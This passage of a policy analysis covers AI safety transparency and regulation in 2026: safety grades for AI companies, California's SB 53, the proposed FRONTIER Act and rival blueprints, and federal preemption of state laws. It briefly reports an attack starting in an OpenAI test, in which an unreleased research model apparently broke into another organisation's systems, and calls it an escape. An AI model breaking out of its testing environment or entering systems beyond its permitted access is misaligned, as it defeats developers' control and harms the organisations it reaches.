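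Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, publicity can raise the lowest scores among large companies towards the average without raising the highest much further.

Rishi Bommasani worked on all three editions, on the White House study and on the California report that recommended more transparency, so these sources' similar conclusions about secretive companies are less independent than they look.

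### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses safety practices more directly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to preparation for existential risks. They used public information and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
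| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this to suggest that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable. Outsiders were publicly grading the companies twice a year, and bad publicity may have slowed the retreat but did not prevent it.

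The grades depend on the experts' judgment and cover more than catastrophic risk, so they can change even when a company's handling of catastrophic risk hasn't. In the latest edition, for example, the experts criticised companies for seeking military work. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of the experts, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. The grades may still be right, but people who disagree with the experts about which dangers matter most could reasonably grade the companies differently.

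Experts who grade AI companies also can't take account of things nobody has told them. OpenAI ranked first for assessing risks because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Nine days after Axios reported the grades on 7 July 2026, Hugging Face announced an attack that had started in one of OpenAI's tests.

### How to tell whether SB 53 works

Researchers will have trouble measuring what SB 53 achieves because it began to apply to the leading American developers all at once, leaving no similar companies without the same duties to compare them with. When Jin and Leslie studied restaurant grades, they could at least compare Los Angeles with places that had none.

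Researchers also can't judge the law by waiting to see whether catastrophes become rarer. Suppose it cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 90 percent to about 95 percent, so ten years without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the law had worked.

Researchers can measure smaller changes in conduct. They could score model reports from before and after January 2026 against the STREAM checklist, using the same questions for both. They could also count the precise promises that companies have added to their safety frameworks or removed from them. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will also be able to check whether companies do what they promise, which researchers cannot establish by scoring public documents.

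## How information leads to stronger measures

Even if disclosure doesn't make companies more careful, it might persuade governments to step in, as SB 53's supporters hoped.

### What a government needs before it can act

Suppose an AI company tells Cal OES, in a confidential summary, that its newest internal model writes most of the code for training its successor, and that engineers check only a tenth of that code. To act on this, the agency needs someone who understands why it is worrying and has the authority to ask for more information, such as logs of what the model changed. Officials also need to have said what level of risk would make them act. Otherwise, they will debate whether the situation is serious enough each time they learn something new. Finally, they need a measure they can apply, such as an order to stop using the model until people have checked its work.

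California has hired some of the staff it would need to respond to AI threats, but it has few of the necessary powers or rules. SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES demand more than companies must already submit. It sets no level of risk at which the state must respond, and it doesn't authorise anyone to restrict a model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in its critique of SB 53 that a federal law would have to give government experts legal powers to respond to an emergency.

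Triggers for stronger measures are hard to write. Everyone can see when a model reaches a precise trigger, such as a score of 80 percent on a hacking test, but the test may soon stop measuring anything important. Anthropic found that passing its quick biology tests did not show that its models were dangerous. A broad trigger such as "severe risk" lasts longer but leaves more room for argument, often when officials need to act quickly.

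### Routes to stronger rules in California

SB 53's review process starts in 2027. The Department of Technology's advice on the law's definitions is due by 1 January, and the first reports on incidents and employees' warnings are due that year.

Legislators may learn very little from the first incident report. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold, and the law didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. The office could therefore report no critical safety incidents in a year when models from three companies got into other organisations' systems. A legislator who read only that report would see no reason to change the law.

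The Department of Technology's review won't correct this, because it covers the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" but not "critical safety incident". Legislators can change that definition, but a California law normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, so an amendment passed in 2027 would apply about a year and a half after the Hugging Face attack. The Legislature can make a law effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

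Rules that tighten automatically can work faster than new legislation. When OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking, it didn't have to wait for a new law before adding safeguards. SB 53 can make a company's promise to add safeguards at a threshold enforceable if the company puts it in its official framework. But the company also chooses the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it, and can rewrite the promise.

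Courts can act without new legislation, but they need an existing law to apply. Under SB 53, a court could order a company to publish a required report, but it couldn't stop the company from releasing a dangerous model that the company had honestly described, unless the release broke the company's own framework.

### What led to action in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law, proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That wording could have excluded much of the Hugging Face incident, for which an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. By 21 August, OpenAI wanted California to cover models in training and testing as well, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53,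 which it had once opposed.

The attack evidently changed OpenAI's position, but no disclosure law had revealed it. Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI then admitted its part. OpenAI's request was also fairly narrow. It concerned only threats to other organisations, so it might not cover an agent that took over part of OpenAI's own network.

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the largest AI developers. The sponsors had already written most of it, and had published a draft covering the same ground on 4 June as part of a larger package called the Great American AI Act. The attack gave them a new argument for the bill. In a statement released by Trahan's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin said an escape like that week's "shouldn't stay behind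 closed doors".

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. Bullock writes that the Trump administration had spent the months before that dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. Mandatory disclosure may have played some part in the change, because SB 53 probably required Anthropic to publish a report once it gave the model to outside partners. But Anthropic had published similar reports before any law required them, so it would probably have published this one anyway.

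The push for audits began before the summer's incidents. Illinois legislators passed their audit law before June, and California's two bills on AI auditors date from 2025. The incidents may have strengthened support for those bills.

Documents required by SB 53 helped the Midas Project accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint has led to no publicly known penalty, but California's Attorney General investigated and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack after the companies involved made it public.

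In its first year, California's SB 53 gave other legislators tested wording but little new evidence. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its list of safety framework topics from the California law, often word for word. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then adopts them for the whole country.

### The FRONTIER Act

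The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would give the federal government much of what California lacks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with the law by promising almost nothing. The under secretary would have to review all developers' incident reports and could issue regulations requiring more detail. Companies could still redact what they publish, but they would have to send the under secretary the unredacted version.

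They would also have to report any theft of model weights or loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified.

The bill has three tiers of duties, which depend on money as well as computing power:

| Tier | Revenue over the past three years | AI spending over the past three years | Main added duties |
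|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Reports on models and incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summaries of internal risks |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

A well-funded laboratory with modest sales would therefore face duties that SB 53 doesn't impose on it, although one with no sales would still escape most of them. The compliance auditor would check whether a company follows its framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough that the benefits of its models outweigh the remaining risk.

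According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

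The bill is clearer about what these powers are than about when the Secretary can use them. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Read literally, this test could cover a model that poses such a chance today, even if the harm might be years away. This ambiguity could lead a cautious Secretary never to use the powers, or let a hostile one use them against a company the president disliked. The company could ask the Secretary for a hearing, but it couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

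Two other provisions are weaker than they might seem. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to that developer. The ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only statements in a company's reports on its models that the company knows are false, so it wouldn't apply to a false claim in a blog post.

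### ARI's and OpenAI's blueprints

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on private auditors and verifiers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* starts with government examiners instead, because ARI thinks no healthy market for private verification exists yet. One team would test models, and another would continuously inspect companies' safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. ARI wants both because a model test can reveal that a company ignored its own threshold, and an inspection can reveal that the company never ran the test.

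Private verifiers could join later, if the government certified that enough good ones existed. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, similar to the arrangement researchers set up for pollution auditors in Gujarat. The government would always do some examinations itself to check the verifiers' work.

ARI would also require companies to report quarterly on how far they have automated their AI research. The reports would include checkable figures, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous research and the share of those systems' output that a person examines. Companies would have four business days to report a major change. In the example at the start of this section, these rules would give officials the facts and the authority to examine the company's records. No company would face a penalty just for telling the truth, which would remove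 one reason to hide bad news.

In an emergency, the government could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This would involve a judge much sooner than the FRONTIER Act would and make political abuse harder. But officials would have only three days to prepare a case about technology that few judges understand. If they failed to persuade the court, the company could resume its work.

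ARI hopes such orders would be rare, because each company's framework would have to state in advance when it will stop. ARI says that if the company and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, development or deployment should halt until they settle the matter. That rule would put the burden of uncertainty on the company. It would also let a regulator stop work for a long time simply by refusing to agree.

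OpenAI's blueprint would give the government information about the most capable models but no power to block their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that already tests models by agreement with companies, would have to evaluate these models before their public release and could recommend safeguards. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

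OpenAI lists what CAISI would need to do this well, including permanent legal status, competitive pay, secure computers for classified work, and experts from national security agencies. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The full amount would pay for 400 specialists at $250,000 each, but CAISI would also need a lot of computing power.

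OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model anyway if CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment. This prevents a slow agency from blocking a release by accident, but it also means Congress could make the testing requirement ineffective by cutting the budget, without repealing it. OpenAI writes that governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, but its plan lets the company that built a dangerous model decide whether to release it.

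| | FRONTIER Act, July text | ARI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines developers | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Government, perhaps later with accredited verifiers | CAISI, plus private auditors and assessors |
| Trigger for an emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Present or imminent severe harm | None |
| First check on an order | Hearing before the Secretary | Court, after 72 hours | No orders |
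| Stricter state laws on the same risks | Barred | Allowed | Barred |

### Government review without a published standard

The federal government already reviews some models before release. Days before the June draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews by federal agencies, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. ARI claims that the administration now regularly prevents releases based on "unspecified criteria".

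If ARI is right, the government can block models without first saying what would lead it to do so. A company can't prepare for a test without knowing the standard, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because of evidence or politics. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But officials could still give a different reason, or persuade a company to delay a release voluntarily.

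The White House accord that AI companies signed in September is voluntary, so it gives officials no new legal power. It has led to some outside scrutiny, since OpenAI presented its four embedded assessments as part of its commitments. But if an assessor found something alarming, the government would still need another law, or the company's cooperation, to act.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

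When Congress regulates something, it can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call *preemption*. States can still demand more than the federal law does if it sets a *floor*, but not if it sets a *ceiling*.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. A court might read "new" as exempting existing laws, but the summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State laws on other subjects, such as protecting children, would survive. SB 53's whistleblower protections probably would too, since they fall outside those areas.

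The clause could also end state duties before the federal ones begin. It has no starting date of its own, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and the Commerce Department would have six months to set up incident reporting. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready.

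Critics of a federal ceiling worry most that it will become outdated. ARI points out that many state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year, so they can probably update a law when needed, while changing a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change. A federal standard based on what lawmakers knew in 2026 could therefore remain in force long after it stopped being adequate. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws.

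The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to challenge other state laws. The ceiling in the July bill covered fewer subjects but had no expiry date.

One reply is that a federal law can leave most people better protected even if it includes a ceiling. Only three states have laws like SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act would add minimum standards and emergency powers that none of those three has. If Congress refuses to pass a bill without a ceiling, rejecting the ceiling means losing those powers. This is a good argument for accepting a strong federal law with a short-lived ceiling, but a poor one for accepting a permanent ceiling, especially when the bill lets officials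 narrow its coverage but not widen it.

### The cost of a patchwork

Supporters of a ceiling say that different rules in every state would waste companies' time and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Houchin made this argument for the June draft. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, has warned that states may define AI products differently or make conflicting demands. He gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do so. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers thought smaller businesses would suffer most and might leave some states.

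The trade association CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, would be extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow that adoption.

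It also has little bearing on frontier safety laws. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but those cover all kinds of subjects. The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions and place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so small businesses that merely use AI have almost nothing to do under them. Still, even large companies can lose time to small differences, such as California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and New York's 72-hour deadline, and the burden would grow if more states wrote their own versions.

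ARI's blueprint would reduce this duplication while still letting states pass stricter rules. A company that followed a federal rule would satisfy any state rule that covered the same conduct and was no stricter. The federal system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force lawmakers to reconsider it.

Trahan moved in a similar direction on 19 November, when she published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act. The Act would now set a minimum standard rather than a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive. She has not released the full text, so it is not yet clear how "more protective" would be judged. The July bill has a shorter reporting deadline than California's law and a broader definition of an incident, but a weaker ban on false statements. If courts compared the laws one duty at a time, California could keep its false-statement rule but lose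 its reporting rule. If they compared the laws as a whole, the companies and the states could argue for years about which was stricter.

### The White House and Utah

The Trump administration has also opposed state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that Trump declared that November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". In December, he issued an executive order that required court challenges to state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

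A letter from the White House then had a large effect on legislation in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, had proposed HB 286, which used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and companies with popular chatbots to publish plans for protecting children. It would also have let employees sue if they suffered retaliation. A House committee approved the bill with no votes against it.

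On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Fiefia withdrew it, and it died in the Senate. The bill followed California's approach closely, so at least its rules for frontier developers would have added relatively little to the patchwork of state laws. The White House didn't propose a compromise, and there was no federal law to take the bill's place.

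After the letter, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027. He said of the proposed three-year freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep their power over matters such as fraud and children's safety.

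### After the November elections

In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By mid-November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Like Grassley's whistleblower bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her changes include the floor, wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

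Trahan may now be able to get a stronger bill through the House but will have more trouble getting it signed. A ceiling was the main thing Republicans stood to gain from her original deal with Obernolte, and Trump has asked for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans there. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding the veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

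Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys other members' proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain kinds of catastrophe. A catastrophe would be easier to recognise than an imminent risk, but a shutdown at that point would come too late for the first victims. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in the House, wants federal safety standards, with independent bodies to verify compliance and fines for companies that break them.

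At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Schruers expected Congress to act on AI but doubted that it would pass a comprehensive law. Fiefia was not confident that one would pass within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center didn't expect one either. States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and until Congress limits how strict state AI laws can be, those states can copy California's law or write a stricter one.
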